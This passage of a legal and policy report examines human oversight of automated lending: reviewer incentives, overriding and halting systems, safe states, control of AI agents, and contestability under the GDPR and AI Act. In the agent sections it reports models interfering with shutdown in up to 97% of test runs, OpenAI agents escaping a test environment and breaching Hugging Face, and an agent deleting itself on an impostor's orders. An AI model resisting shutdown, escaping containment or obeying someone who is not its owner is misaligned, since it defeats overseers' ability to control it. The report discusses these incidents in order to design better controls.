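| Ordinary review of the least certain cases | 1,000 | 200 | 35% |
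| One planted case per reviewer per day | 960 | 192 | About 36% |
| Two more minutes for written reasons | About 909 | About 182 | About 39% |
| Judgement first, with 200 approvals in the queue | 800 | 160 | About 44% |
| Two independent reviewers for each case | 500 | 100 | 70% for the pair |

If reviewers rely too much on the model, planted cases and written reasons are worthwhile even if they help only a little. Hiding the recommendation has to help more to be worthwhile, but it is the only one of these measures that directly removes the model's influence from the reviewer's first judgement. The lender could first try it on one reviewer's cases and see whether that reviewer catches more errors.

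### What an employer's incentives can undo

Better interfaces may make little difference if reviewers do what their employer rewards. Australia's Robodebt scheme supports that view. Between 2016 and 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and sent out debt notices when the figures did not match. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could override the system, but many processed them without proper review. Their targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy, which a clearer interface would not have changed.

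The Joint Research Centre's study also included follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their company's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they prioritised the company.

Design and incentives are less separate than the objection implies, though it is right that no interface can make up for a bonus that depends on confirming refusals. The number of clicks needed to disagree is an incentive, as is a counter of closed files or a message that sends every reversal to a manager for approval. These are all design features that someone chose and can change. The Polish clerks' main problem was lack of time, which an employer can fix without changing anyone's values.

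Even without targets, reviewers in lending have a less obvious incentive to confirm the system's refusals. If a reviewer overturns a refusal and the borrower defaults, the lender's records link the bad loan to the reviewer. The lender never learns of a wrongly confirmed refusal, because the applicant goes elsewhere. A cautious reviewer will therefore confirm refusals however the interface is designed.

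The lender can partly correct this by judging reversals as a group. Careful reviewers overturn 180 of the 1,000 least certain refusals, 140 of them correctly. Some of the resulting loans will fail, and a manager who investigates only the failures will conclude that reviewers are too generous. It is fairer to have someone else examine a random sample of both confirmed and overturned refusals without knowing the outcome. That way, a wrongly confirmed refusal counts against a reviewer as much as a wrongly granted loan.

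Reviewers also need to know when they are expected to disagree with the system, and participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for better guidance on this. The lender could state in writing that staff must overturn a refusal if the file shows that the applicant meets the criteria, even if the model's confidence is very high, and that they don't need a manager's permission. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops also wanted clear responsibilities, as well as a chance to discuss cases with other overseers. A weekly meeting about difficult files would take two reviewers perhaps eight hours a month, enough time for 24 examinations. It would also let a reviewer who is afraid to overturn refusals alone find out whether a colleague has the same doubts.

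Authorities have some legal power over these incentives. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires overseers to have authority and support, and reviewers who lose money by disagreeing with the system arguably have neither. A data protection authority assessing whether human involvement is meaningful can already ask for the lender's targets and bonus rules along with its screenshots.

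## Overriding, stopping and reversing a system, including AI agents

Even a reviewer with enough time, good information and a supportive employer cannot prevent a wrong refusal if the software sends it anyway. "Human override" can mean four different acts, and each needs its own controls. Overriding an output changes one result, such as a refusal. Stopping processing for one person takes that person's data out of use while the system continues to handle everyone else. Halting the system stops it for everybody, but the lender's earlier refusals remain in force. Undoing the system's effects corrects what it has already caused, such as a letter or an entry in a customer's record. Software that supports one of these acts may not support the others.

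| Act | Main provisions | What the lender's software must do |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding one output | Article 14(4)(d) AI Act | Replace the recommendation with the reviewer's decision in every program that uses it |
| Stopping processing for one person | Articles 18 and 21 GDPR | Take one application out of the automated route without refusing it |
| Halting the system | Article 14(4)(e) AI Act, and Article 26(5) for the deployer's duty to suspend use | Stop new decisions and hold the unfinished ones |
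| Undoing effects | Article 14(4)(d) AI Act, and Articles 16, 17 and 19 GDPR | Find every affected decision, correct it and inform whoever received the wrong data |

In the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, Article 14(4)(d) of the EU AI Act contains nothing about what other programs or people have already done with an output before the overseer reverses it. The GDPR's rules on correcting data therefore matter more for undoing those effects.

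### Stopping the processing of one person's data

Affected people's right to have a system stop using their data comes from the GDPR, not from the AI Act, which gives controls to the overseer. The right takes three forms that are easy to confuse.

Article 21 lets people object, on grounds relating to their own situation, to processing that the controller bases on its legitimate interests or on a public task. The controller must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. It must always stop if the objection concerns direct marketing. The right does not cover processing necessary for a contract, so an applicant can't use Article 21 against the scoring if the lender validly relies on the loan contract. The applicant can object if the lender relies on its legitimate interests to train a new model on the same file.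 If the lender relies on consent, the applicant can withdraw it.

Article 18 of the GDPR lets a person restrict processing, which pauses most uses of their data. This applies, among other cases, while the controller considers an objection or checks data whose accuracy the person disputes. Meanwhile, the controller may store the data but may otherwise use them only with the person's consent or for a few purposes, such as legal claims. It must tell the person before it lifts the restriction.

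Suppose an applicant tells the lender that a missed payment belongs to someone else. The software should mark the data as restricted, take the application out of the automated route and stop any deadline that would lead to a refusal. With the applicant's consent, a reviewer can examine the file while the data is restricted. It would be careless to hide the entry and let the model score the rest of the file, because the gap might lower the applicant's score, or to leave the application in the queue until it expired.

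Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, for example when the controller no longer needs the data or had no legal basis for using them. Erasure prevents future use of the data but does not reverse a lender's refusal, and it could remove the evidence that the refusal was wrong. The lender may keep what it needs for legal claims, which can include the decision record, even after an erasure request. Applicants who want a different result should ask for a correction or human intervention, and the lender's online form should explain this before they choose "delete my data".

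Under Article 19, the controller must tell everyone who received the data from it about any correction, erasure or restriction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Controllers normally have up to a month to answer a request under any of these rights. That is too slow when a refusal takes effect the next day, so the software should apply the pause as soon as the request arrives.

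### Time and separation between a recommendation and its effects

A refusal is much easier to cancel before the applicant receives it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) proposes that the law require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect, but only for actions whose potential harm justifies it. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settlement, and deleted data would stay recoverable during the delay.

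How long the software should hold refusal letters depends on how quickly the organisation notices a fault. The lender's model handles about 500 applications per working day and recommends refusing about 150 of them. Suppose a faulty update raises that to 225. Chance typically moves the daily figure by only about ten, so an automatic count would reveal the fault the same evening. If the software holds each letter for one working day, staff can still cancel all 225. If staff check the totals only on Friday evening, the 900 letters from Monday to Thursday have already gone out, about 300 of them to people whom the model would not have refused before the update.

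Payments need a holding period too, because the lender can withdraw a letter more easily than it can recover money. But holding periods also make people wait for decisions that were correct. The lender could reduce these delays by releasing each refusal as soon as a reviewer has examined it and holding only the rest.

The software should also separate the component that recommends from the one that acts. If one program calculates the score, changes the applicant's record and sends the letter, overseers can stop the letters only by stopping everything. In a better design, the model can only place recommendations in a queue. A second program sends letters and makes payments, checking before each action for an override, a restriction or a general halt. Overseers can then switch off the second program while the model continues to score, and check whether a correction has worked before any applicant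 is affected.

This separation also allows more precise stops, such as holding only the refusals of applicants with two jobs, if the software can select applications by number of jobs as well as by product and model version.

### Restoring an earlier version and repairing past decisions

When an update causes the fault, the quickest remedy is often to restore the previous version. The lender needs the old model, its cut-off score and the programs that prepared its data, because an old model may misread data in a new format. The lender should also practise switching back. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022, as Perez describes it, requires developers to document a rollback plan and how long the rollback takes to reach every place where the system runs. Restoring an earlier version does not help if it has the same fault. If the model has never counted second jobs, for example, the lender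 has to halt the affected refusals and wait for a correction.

Restoring the software does not help people it has already refused. If the second-job fault caused 150 wrong refusals a month and ran for three months, the lender has to find 450 people. Staff can identify them from the decision records, but examining all 450 cases properly takes 150 hours, nearly half of a month's review time. Staff then have to replace each refusal letter, correct the customer's record, inform anyone else who received the wrong result and remove the false label from any training data.

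By then, some applicants will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and software cannot undo those loans. The lender can offer these applicants a new loan or compensation, but the fact that some effects cannot be reversed is a reason to spend more on holding periods than on repair tools.

### What counts as a safe state

Perez points out that the AI Act requires a halt in a safe state but doesn't define that state or explain how to reach it. A workable definition is a state in which the halted system causes no further harm. Whether a stop meets that definition depends on what happens to people while the system is off, so the same kind of stop can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another.

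If the lender halts its system, applications should wait for a person instead of all being refused, but this queue is safe only for a while. The lender's staff can properly examine 50 applications a day, and 500 arrive each day. After a three-day halt, 1,350 applications are still waiting, which is 27 days' work for the current staff. To keep up by hand, the lender would need about 21 full-time reviewers instead of two.

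The lender therefore has to decide in advance which cases come first. Perez argues that banks, hospitals and utilities should have a duty to maintain a defined minimum service when an AI system stops, and finds no such duty in current law. If one applicant in ten urgently needs an answer, the lender's staff can just manage the resulting 50 cases a day. Everyone else should receive a message with a realistic date. Reviewers also need to stay in practice, for example by regularly assessing applications before they see the score.

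**A hospital triage tool.** Annex III of the AI Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. If a tool that ranks waiting patients by urgency is stopped, leaving the queue as it stands is dangerous, because a patient's condition can worsen and new arrivals have no rank. In a safe state, nurses take over the ranking within minutes, using a protocol they know. The screen marks the last ranking as out of date, and unranked patients see a nurse first instead of going to the end of the list. The hospital can reach this state only if every shift includes someone who can triage without the tool.

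Stopping a moving machine can itself injure someone. A robot arm may drop its load if it loses power, and an escalator that halts abruptly can throw its riders. Machinery standards therefore distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. A driverless car that stops in the fast lane is not in a safe state until it reaches the side of the road. It has to get there by itself, because nobody can take over within a second.

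These differences also affect who should be able to stop the system. Anyone next to an escalator should be able to press the stop button without a password. At the lender, such a button would let one careless employee delay 500 applicants a day. According to Perez, California's rules for oil refineries offer a better model, in which any employee may recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge may order one. Likewise, any reviewer at the lender could hold a group of refusals for a day, while the oversight manager decides whether to halt the model.

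Someone must also decide when to restart the system. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found none that specifies who may authorise a restart or on what evidence. The lender could require that someone other than the person who made the correction approve the restart, after checking how the corrected model scores the applications on hold.

### When the overseer does not respond

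Even a clearly visible control may go unused. In February 2026, an escalator near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transport authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that instructions help. But training and a formal duty are not always enough. Perez, who recounts both incidents, also cites research showing that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to.

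Perez also had two language models classify incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents in the final analysis, nothing stopped the system. The database collects cases in which harm occurred, so it largely misses successful early stops, and the figure does not show how often stops fail in general. Where a stop was possible but absent, incidents involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means to intervene. For harms such as biased risk scoring, someone usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. The lender can assign that authority in a written rule.

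Designers therefore have to decide what the software does when a deadline passes and nobody has acted. Suppose that each month, 50 of the 1,000 least certain refusals are still unopened when the holding period ends. About ten of these are wrong, since 200 of the 1,000 are. The software could do one of three things:

- Send the refusals. About ten people who meet the criteria don't get a loan.
- Approve the applications. About 40 people who do not meet the criteria get a loan.
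- Keep the applications on hold. Staff have to find one extra day a month to examine them.

For the lender, keeping applications on hold until someone reviews them is clearly best. It also avoids a legal problem, because a refusal that the software sends when the review time runs out is a solely automated decision, even if it carries a reviewer's name. The log should record cases that run out of time as "expired", never as "confirmed".

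The hold also needs a time limit, because an application left on hold indefinitely is in effect refused. After one day, the software could pass the case to a colleague. After three days, it could alert the oversight manager and give the applicant a date for the decision.

In other settings, the best default depends on which outcome does the least harm and is easiest to reverse. An unanswered triage alert should go to another clinician within minutes, and the patient should move up the list in the meantime. A machine whose operator does not react should begin a controlled stop. These defaults determine what happens to people when nobody responds, so an organisation should approve them as carefully as its lending criteria.

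### AI agents and the control that Article 14 presupposes

An AI agent plans a task and carries it out in many steps, using tools such as email, databases and payment systems. Companies already use agents to write software and run business processes, but the agents' developers publish little about how to control them. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Perez cites, reviewed 30 deployed agents and found that the developers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety test results.

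Suppose the lender uses an agent to complete unfinished applications. The agent reads each file, asks the applicant for missing documents, updates the record and closes inactive applications. It handles 2,000 applications a month and takes about ten actions on each. If staff spent one minute checking each of these 20,000 actions, they would use all 333 hours of their review time.

Collecting documents is probably not credit scoring, but the agent would be a high-risk system if the lender intended it to assess whether people can repay. Article 22 GDPR could apply in either case, because an applicant whose file the agent closes doesn't get a loan.

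*Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14(4) of the AI Act presupposes a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents. Gardhouse and colleagues give several reasons:

- Overseers must be able to follow what the system is doing. Agents can act faster than people can read, sometimes together with other agents, and nobody fully understands how they reach their decisions.
- Emergency switches that react to particular events work only if someone can specify those events in advance. Agents often operate in situations that nobody foresaw.
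- Returning to an earlier state requires a clearly defined safe state. If an agent has taken an irreversible step, there may be none.
- The provider of an agent often builds it on another company's model, and the AI Act does not require that company to disclose enough for close oversight.

They add that close oversight is expensive and takes away much of the benefit of using an agent.

Their opening example shows the problem with monitoring actions one at a time. In 2025, Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. The agent lost money by repeatedly selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. A later version did much better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An overseer reviewing each discount separately might have approved many of them.

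The argument about emergency switches is only partly convincing. An automatic switch needs a predefined trigger, but a person can press a stop button after seeing something that nobody predicted. The harder problem is ensuring that someone notices it. The reasons given also don't show that Article 14 is wrong to require control. If a provider cannot make a high-risk agent possible to oversee, the natural legal conclusion is that it may not sell that agent for high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more convincingly that the Act gives providers and authorities little help in judging when an agent cannot be overseen.

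### Limits fixed in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that people cannot review every action of an agent without losing the benefit of using one. They also think that reviewing only overall patterns comes too late to prevent some harms. Their answer is to do more of the work before the agent acts. The person responsible writes down the conditions under which it may operate, inspects what it did and revises the conditions. They call this document a "normative agenda" and give it four kinds of content, which the lender could fill in as follows:

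- **Purposes.** The agent obtains missing documents so that the lender can decide the application.
- **Boundaries.** It may read the file and send standard messages. It may not close an application, change a declared income or contact an employer.
- **Considerations.** Applicants who need documents from abroad should get more time.
- **Triggers for referral.** The agent passes the case to a person after two unanswered messages, or if documents contradict each other.

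The last item means that people still intervene while the agent is working, but under conditions set beforehand.

Inspection has to cover whole sequences of actions. In an example from Baum and colleagues, an agent manages a professor's calendar and has a good reason for each meeting it declines. Over a week, however, it mostly turns away students who need supervision, which the professor would never have wanted. The lender's agent could similarly do the least for applicants with unusual documents. Reading 50 complete case histories a month, at ten minutes each, takes about eight hours. But more than a third of the time, a random sample of 50 would miss a fault that affects 2% of applicants, so the lender should also compare results by group.

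A written boundary is not a reliable control if it exists only as an instruction to the model. Perez describes experiments in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even though the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. These situations were artificial, and such behaviour was much rarer in a more realistic test. A model's output has an effect only when another program carries it out, so the lender should enforce the boundaries at that point. If the agent's account has no permission to close applications, the agent can't close one, whatever the model produces.

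Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, recommend a similar structure. They explain how the Council's data protection treaty, Convention 108+, applies to systems built on large language models, and create no new obligations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* that the August version would limit each agent's access to what its task requires and let the controller revoke that access without delay. Permission to read data would be separate from permission to change, send or delete it. Any action with significant or irreversible effects would first need review by a person with real authority to stop it.

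External limits can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test with reduced safeguards escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Limits therefore need monitoring that is independent of the agent.

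Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14, and that external limits and the ability to revise the agenda support the powers to override and stop the system in Article 14(4)(d) and (e). But the lender would still need a working stop control, since a list of limits does not interrupt the system. Baum and colleagues also concede that documented agendas and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. Their framework makes this illusion easier to recognise but does not prevent it.

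They conclude that current agents do not appear to meet the conditions for this kind of oversight, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until the agents do. They leave open whether Article 14 requires this in every case, because it requires only proportionate oversight. Their conclusion is persuasive for an agent with broad access to customers' files and accounts. It is less persuasive for an agent that can only read a file and send three standard messages, because the lender can verify those limits without understanding the model. A lender could reasonably start with the second agent and leave closing applications to its staff.

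The AI Act leaves some doubt about who should write the agenda. Baum and colleagues mostly expect the deployer to write it, but it is unclear whether writing it could count as a substantial modification and make the deployer a provider. The lender can reduce that risk by choosing a product whose provider planned for customers to set their own limits.

### Where to stop an agent

Switching off a scoring model ends its output, but an agent may leave work running in several places. Perez identifies six points where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies usually control these points, and none of them provides a complete stop. For instance, if the model stops producing output, other programs may still carry out its earlier instructions.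 Cutting the power can destroy the logs and does not recall messages already sent.

For the lender, the connections to its own email and database are the best place to start, because it controls them. It could stop the agent in this order:

1. Withdraw the agent's permission to send, change or delete anything.
2. Cancel its scheduled tasks and any messages that have not gone out.
3. Stop the agent's program.
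4. Secure the logs and a list of completed actions where the agent cannot change them.
5. Give the unfinished applications to staff, and correct the actions that were wrong.

Speed matters because the agent takes about 125 actions an hour. If staff need half an hour to notice a fault and withdraw its permissions, it will have completed about 60 more actions by then. Delaying outgoing messages by an hour would let staff cancel any the agent wrote in that half hour.

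The stop command should go through the lender's own access controls and not through a message to the agent, because an overseer does not control an agent that obeys anyone who sounds convincing. Perez mentions an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files on the orders of a stranger posing as its owner.

The AI Act does little to coordinate a stop that involves several companies. The deployer must suspend use and report a risk, and the provider must report serious incidents within days. As Perez notes, these duties set the order in which the parties inform each other, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. Authorities can order a provider to withdraw or recall a system, which can include disabling it, but they have no power over the stop button in Article 14. The lender should therefore agree with its suppliers on whom to call, how quickly they must act and how they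 will confirm that the system has stopped.

The lender also has to prepare for a stop that it did not choose. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned on 1 July. If the lender's agent had depended on one of these models, about 1,200 unfinished applications would have arrived in the meantime, and staff would have had to handle them without the agent.

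## Letting affected people contest a decision

An overseer can correct a wrong refusal only after noticing it, and the applicant often notices first, because they know about the second job or know that the missed payment belongs to someone else. Contestability means that a system lets affected people challenge a decision and have it changed. Human oversight is different because the organisation starts it and decides what to look at. An explanation is not enough either, because an applicant may learn exactly why the model recommended a refusal and still have nobody to send evidence to, such as a payslip.

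### Why contesting belongs in the design

In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) proposes "contestability by design" because the right to human intervention has both legal and practical weaknesses. Legally, it is unclear whether the right covers only decisions in which no person was involved or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. The SCHUFA ruling has since extended the right to some scores, but not to refusals that a competent employee properly examined. In practice, people may lack the information they need to use the right, and the person who intervenes may add biases of their own. Almada concludes that contestability must be a requirement at every stage of a system's life.

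A review after the decision also comes too late to prevent some harms. An applicant who needed the loan for a rental deposit may have lost the flat by the time the lender reverses its decision. Some faults, such as an application form with no field for a second job, are hard to fix by reviewing a single case.

Affected people can point out such faults before the system goes into use. Suppose the lender shows a draft form and a list of the model's inputs to twelve people with irregular incomes. If one of them asks where income from second jobs is counted, the lender may avoid 150 wrong refusals a month. Twelve people can't represent everyone who applies, so the lender should also ask organisations such as debt advice charities. It needs to consult both groups before it signs the purchase contract, because it may be unable to change the model afterwards.

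### More than asking for a person

Article 22(3) GDPR lists the right to contest a decision separately from the rights to obtain human intervention and to express a point of view. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argues that contesting a decision must therefore mean more than exercising those two rights. Sarra traces the word to the Roman *litis contestatio*, the stage of a lawsuit at which the parties fixed what they were arguing about. On this reading, contesting requires arguments, evidence and a judgment that responds to them. If an applicant contests a refusal and an employee confirms it after checking only that the model worked correctly, the employee has intervened but has not dealt with the applicant's challenge.

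Sarra also notes that once a competent employee has intervened, the decision is arguably no longer solely automated, so the right to contest it might disappear. A company could exploit this by telling a qualified employee to confirm every refusal. Sarra argues that the right ends only if the employee changes the decision, because a bare confirmation leaves the applicant in the same position as before. This fits the 2018 guidelines, under which token involvement does not count as human involvement. It is less clear what should happen if the employee reconsiders everything and still refuses. The fairest test is probably whether the employee answered the applicant's argument.

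Sarra goes further and infers a right to an impartial decision from the right to contest. Article 22(3) does not require one, and the lender's own employee is never fully neutral. A realistic minimum is a reviewer who did not make the first decision and whose pay does not depend on confirming it. Applicants who want an independent judgment can still go to the data protection authority or a court.

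### Features of a contestable system

Researchers who study the design of contestable AI describe five features that such a system should have. At the lender, they could take these forms:

- Built-in safeguards limit what the system can do alone. For example, a second model checks each refusal and passes any disagreement to a person.
- Interactive controls let reviewers correct a result, and let applicants add facts that the model did not have.
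- Explanations cover the lender's rules and reasons as well as the model's calculation.
- A request for review leads to an exchange with a person who can change the decision.
- Tools for outside scrutiny let applicants, charities and authorities examine how the system treats whole groups.

The same research describes six development practices. Before building or buying a system, the organisation anticipates possible harms and decides what people will be able to contest. It then lets affected people argue about the choice of data and model, and tests the system with them before launch. After launch, it monitors results and uses successful challenges to improve the system. Throughout, it trains the people who use the system and allows trusted third parties to inspect it.

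Much of this research is conceptual, and few of the proposals have a track record in working systems. The lists are most useful for finding gaps. For example, a lender that has followed the AI Act closely will probably have good controls for its reviewers, because Article 14 concerns overseers, but it may have no way for applicants with the same complaint to challenge the model together.

### What the lender must explain under the GDPR

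Article 22(3) does not set out a procedure for contesting a decision, although the GDPR's usual one-month deadline for answering requests applies. The applicant needs to know what to dispute in order to use the right.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU clarified how much a controller has to explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK little more than that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The Vienna court that referred the case said the information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

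The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of a solely automated decision. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending a mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step does not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. A controller also cannot refuse because its system is too complex. The Court suggested that saying how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation) may be enough. The Vienna court's expert had wanted much more, including the formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

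Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold information on that ground must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied people access when doing so would protect a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

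Our lender must explain a refusal even if the software company owns the trade secrets involved. Its purchase contract should therefore allow it to give applicants the main reasons and to give an authority everything else.

The lender also has good reason not to leave disputes to the courts. CK's dispute concerned a €10 contract. She obtained a judgment in her favour in October 2019, which became final, but more than five years later the courts were still deciding what the company had to tell her.

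### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's right to an explanation extends to decisions that a human made with the help of an AI system. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, affected people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

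The Act's preamble is narrower, referring to decisions "based mainly upon" the output (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 171*). If a reviewer examined the file for 20 minutes, the lender could argue that a refusal was not based mainly on the model. Applicants would then get less explanation the more carefully the lender reviewed their cases, which can hardly be the article's purpose.

Article 86(3) limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no such right. At the lender, Article 86 would then matter only for refusals that a reviewer properly examined.

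The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive fills much of this gap for consumer loans. It requires member states to let consumers obtain an explanation, express their point of view and request a review whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if the processing is not solely automated. Article 86 may therefore add little for most of the lender's customers, but it could help a sole trader who borrows for a business.

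| What the applicant wants | Nobody examined the refusal | A reviewer properly examined the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of wrong data | Article 16 GDPR | Article 16 GDPR |
| An explanation | Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Consumer credit law, or Article 86 of the AI Act for other borrowers |
| A person's review and a chance to contest the refusal | Article 22(3) GDPR, if the lender relies on a contract or consent | Consumer credit law, but no equivalent right in the GDPR or the AI Act |

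It is debatable when Article 86 starts to apply. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the original date, 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the main rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III now start in December 2027. The lender can avoid having to draw most of these distinctions by offering every refused applicant the same explanation and the same route to a new decision.

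### One applicant's route to a new decision

Suppose the software refuses an applicant who would have needed €200 more in monthly income to be approved. The applicant earns €300 a month from a second job, which the model does not count, and nobody at the lender has examined the file.

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) suggests learning from Australian administrative law, which lets people challenge government decisions. Good practice there is to warn people when a decision is likely to go against them and let them respond before it becomes final. The lender could likewise send a provisional refusal and allow ten days for a reply, so that an applicant can prevent a mistake instead of having to get it reversed. A refusal that nobody examines is still a solely automated decision, even if the applicant was warned.

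The notice also has to state how to contest the refusal. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users by Myers West, in which 245 had chosen not to appeal when their content was removed. Some did not know how to appeal, and others expected no response. The lender's letter should therefore contain a direct link, a telephone number and a date by which a person will answer.

The letter explaining the decision should list the income that the model counted, which is the applicant's salary alone, and state that another €200 a month would have changed the result. The applicant can then see what is missing and that it matters, which "insufficient income", though true, would not show. The software should generate this letter from the decision record, so that the reasons match what the model did.

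A clear letter can also help the lender find errors. In the earlier calculation, staff examined the 780 least certain refusals in advance and about 220 on request, and corrected about 119 errors a month. Only about ten of those corrections came from requests, although about 144 of the refusals not examined in advance were wrong. If a clear letter prompts half of the 144 wrongly refused applicants to contest while the number of requests stays the same, staff correct about 50 errors on request and about 160 in total.

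The people the model treats worst may not be the best at writing letters, so applicants should be able to contest a decision by telephone and to have a relative or debt adviser act for them.

The form for contesting a refusal should ask whether a fact is wrong, is missing, or is correct but should not count. Our applicant chooses "missing" and uploads a payslip and an employment contract. The lender confirms it has received them and puts the refusal on hold.

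Lyons and colleagues ask whether a review by an algorithm would produce the same decision. Here it would, because the model still ignores second jobs. The file must therefore go to a reviewer who can overrule the model and consider the new evidence. If one of the lender's two reviewers has already examined the refusal, the other should take the case. The reviewer checks the payslip, finds that the applicant meets the lender's criteria and approves the loan. The lender then corrects the applicant's record and withdraws the refusal.

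If the reviewer confirmed the refusal instead, the applicant would need an explanation. The lender could model it on a statement of reasons in Australian administrative law, which contains the findings on important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. This could fit on one page, along with how to complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

The applicant now has a loan, but other people with second jobs do not. Lyons and colleagues warn that reviewing individual decisions may not reveal systemic problems. The reviewer should therefore record the cause of the error, so the lender can find and reopen the other cases itself. Otherwise the lender would correct the error only for people with the time and confidence to complain.

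### When the applicant accepts the facts but disputes their relevance

Correcting data does not help applicants whose data is already correct. Suppose a model recommends refusing a trainee doctor's application because it treats frequent moves as a risk, and the doctor's records correctly show four moves in three years. The doctor argues that hospitals require trainees to move, so moving often is not evidence of whether a trainee repays debts.

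People affected by other systems raise the same objection. For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 holiday-home landlords about a system for detecting illegal rentals. One asked how a 35-square-metre flat and a neighbour's complaint could prove that someone was renting illegally.

A counterfactual explanation does not settle this kind of dispute. The lender can tell the doctor that it would have approved the application with two moves instead of four, but the doctor wants to know why moves should count at all. Sarra distinguishes a description of how a machine reached its result from a justification of that result, and argues that the dispute should determine how much of each the person receives.

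The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling does not clearly go that far. It requires the controller to explain the principles it applied, but not to prove that they are good. But if people could contest only facts, the right to contest would add little to the right to correct wrong data. The better reading is that the lender must consider and answer the doctor's argument, but need not agree with it.

The doctor's complaint contains two claims, which different people should decide. The reviewer can decide whether the moves are relevant in this case. To make that possible, the software must let the reviewer set a factor aside and record why, not just correct data and rerun the model. If the reviewer accepts the argument, other trainee doctors should get the same treatment.

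The oversight manager, not a single reviewer, should decide whether moves should count for any applicant, and can ask the software company for evidence. Suppose 6% of frequent movers missed payments, compared with 4% of other borrowers. Moves then have some predictive value on average, but the figures don't show whether that holds for trainee doctors. The figures also can't settle whether the lender should refuse people for a reason they can't control. That is a choice about lending policy, and the lender should defend it as one instead of attributing it to the model.

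### Whether a process that seems fair corrects mistakes

Yurrita and colleagues followed their interviews with an online experiment in which 223 people read about a city that used AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In some versions, the AI alone decided whether to send the owner a warning, while in others it flagged suspicious properties and a civil servant decided. The versions also differed in the type of model and in whether the data came from public registers or cameras.

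Participants gave higher ratings for the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, and for the fairness of the process, when a civil servant decided. The difference in perceived fairness was about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale, and further analysis linked it to perceived ability and integrity. The average benevolence rating was still negative with a civil servant, at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 without one. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a significant effect on perceived integrity by itself.

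The person's role may explain why some earlier studies found no such benefit. In this experiment, the civil servant made the final decision, while in several earlier ones a person only supervised the AI. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports one of these earlier experiments, on loan approvals. Explanations and a way to appeal made the process seem fairer, but human oversight had no clear effect. For the lender, this suggests that applicants will value a letter that explains the decision well and a way to get a new decision more than being told that someone monitors the model.

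All of these findings concern perceptions. The participants in the 2025 experiment read about someone else's case, and nobody measured whether the civil servant caught more errors than the AI. A process can seem fair and still correct few errors. One lender might telephone everyone who contests a refusal, listen politely and confirm every decision. Another might send short, formal letters and overturn 50 of the 72 wrong refusals that people contest. Applicants could easily rate the first lender as fairer, because they usually can't tell whether their own refusal was wrong. Sarra makes the related point that people's acceptance of a result does not show that anyone has justified it to them.

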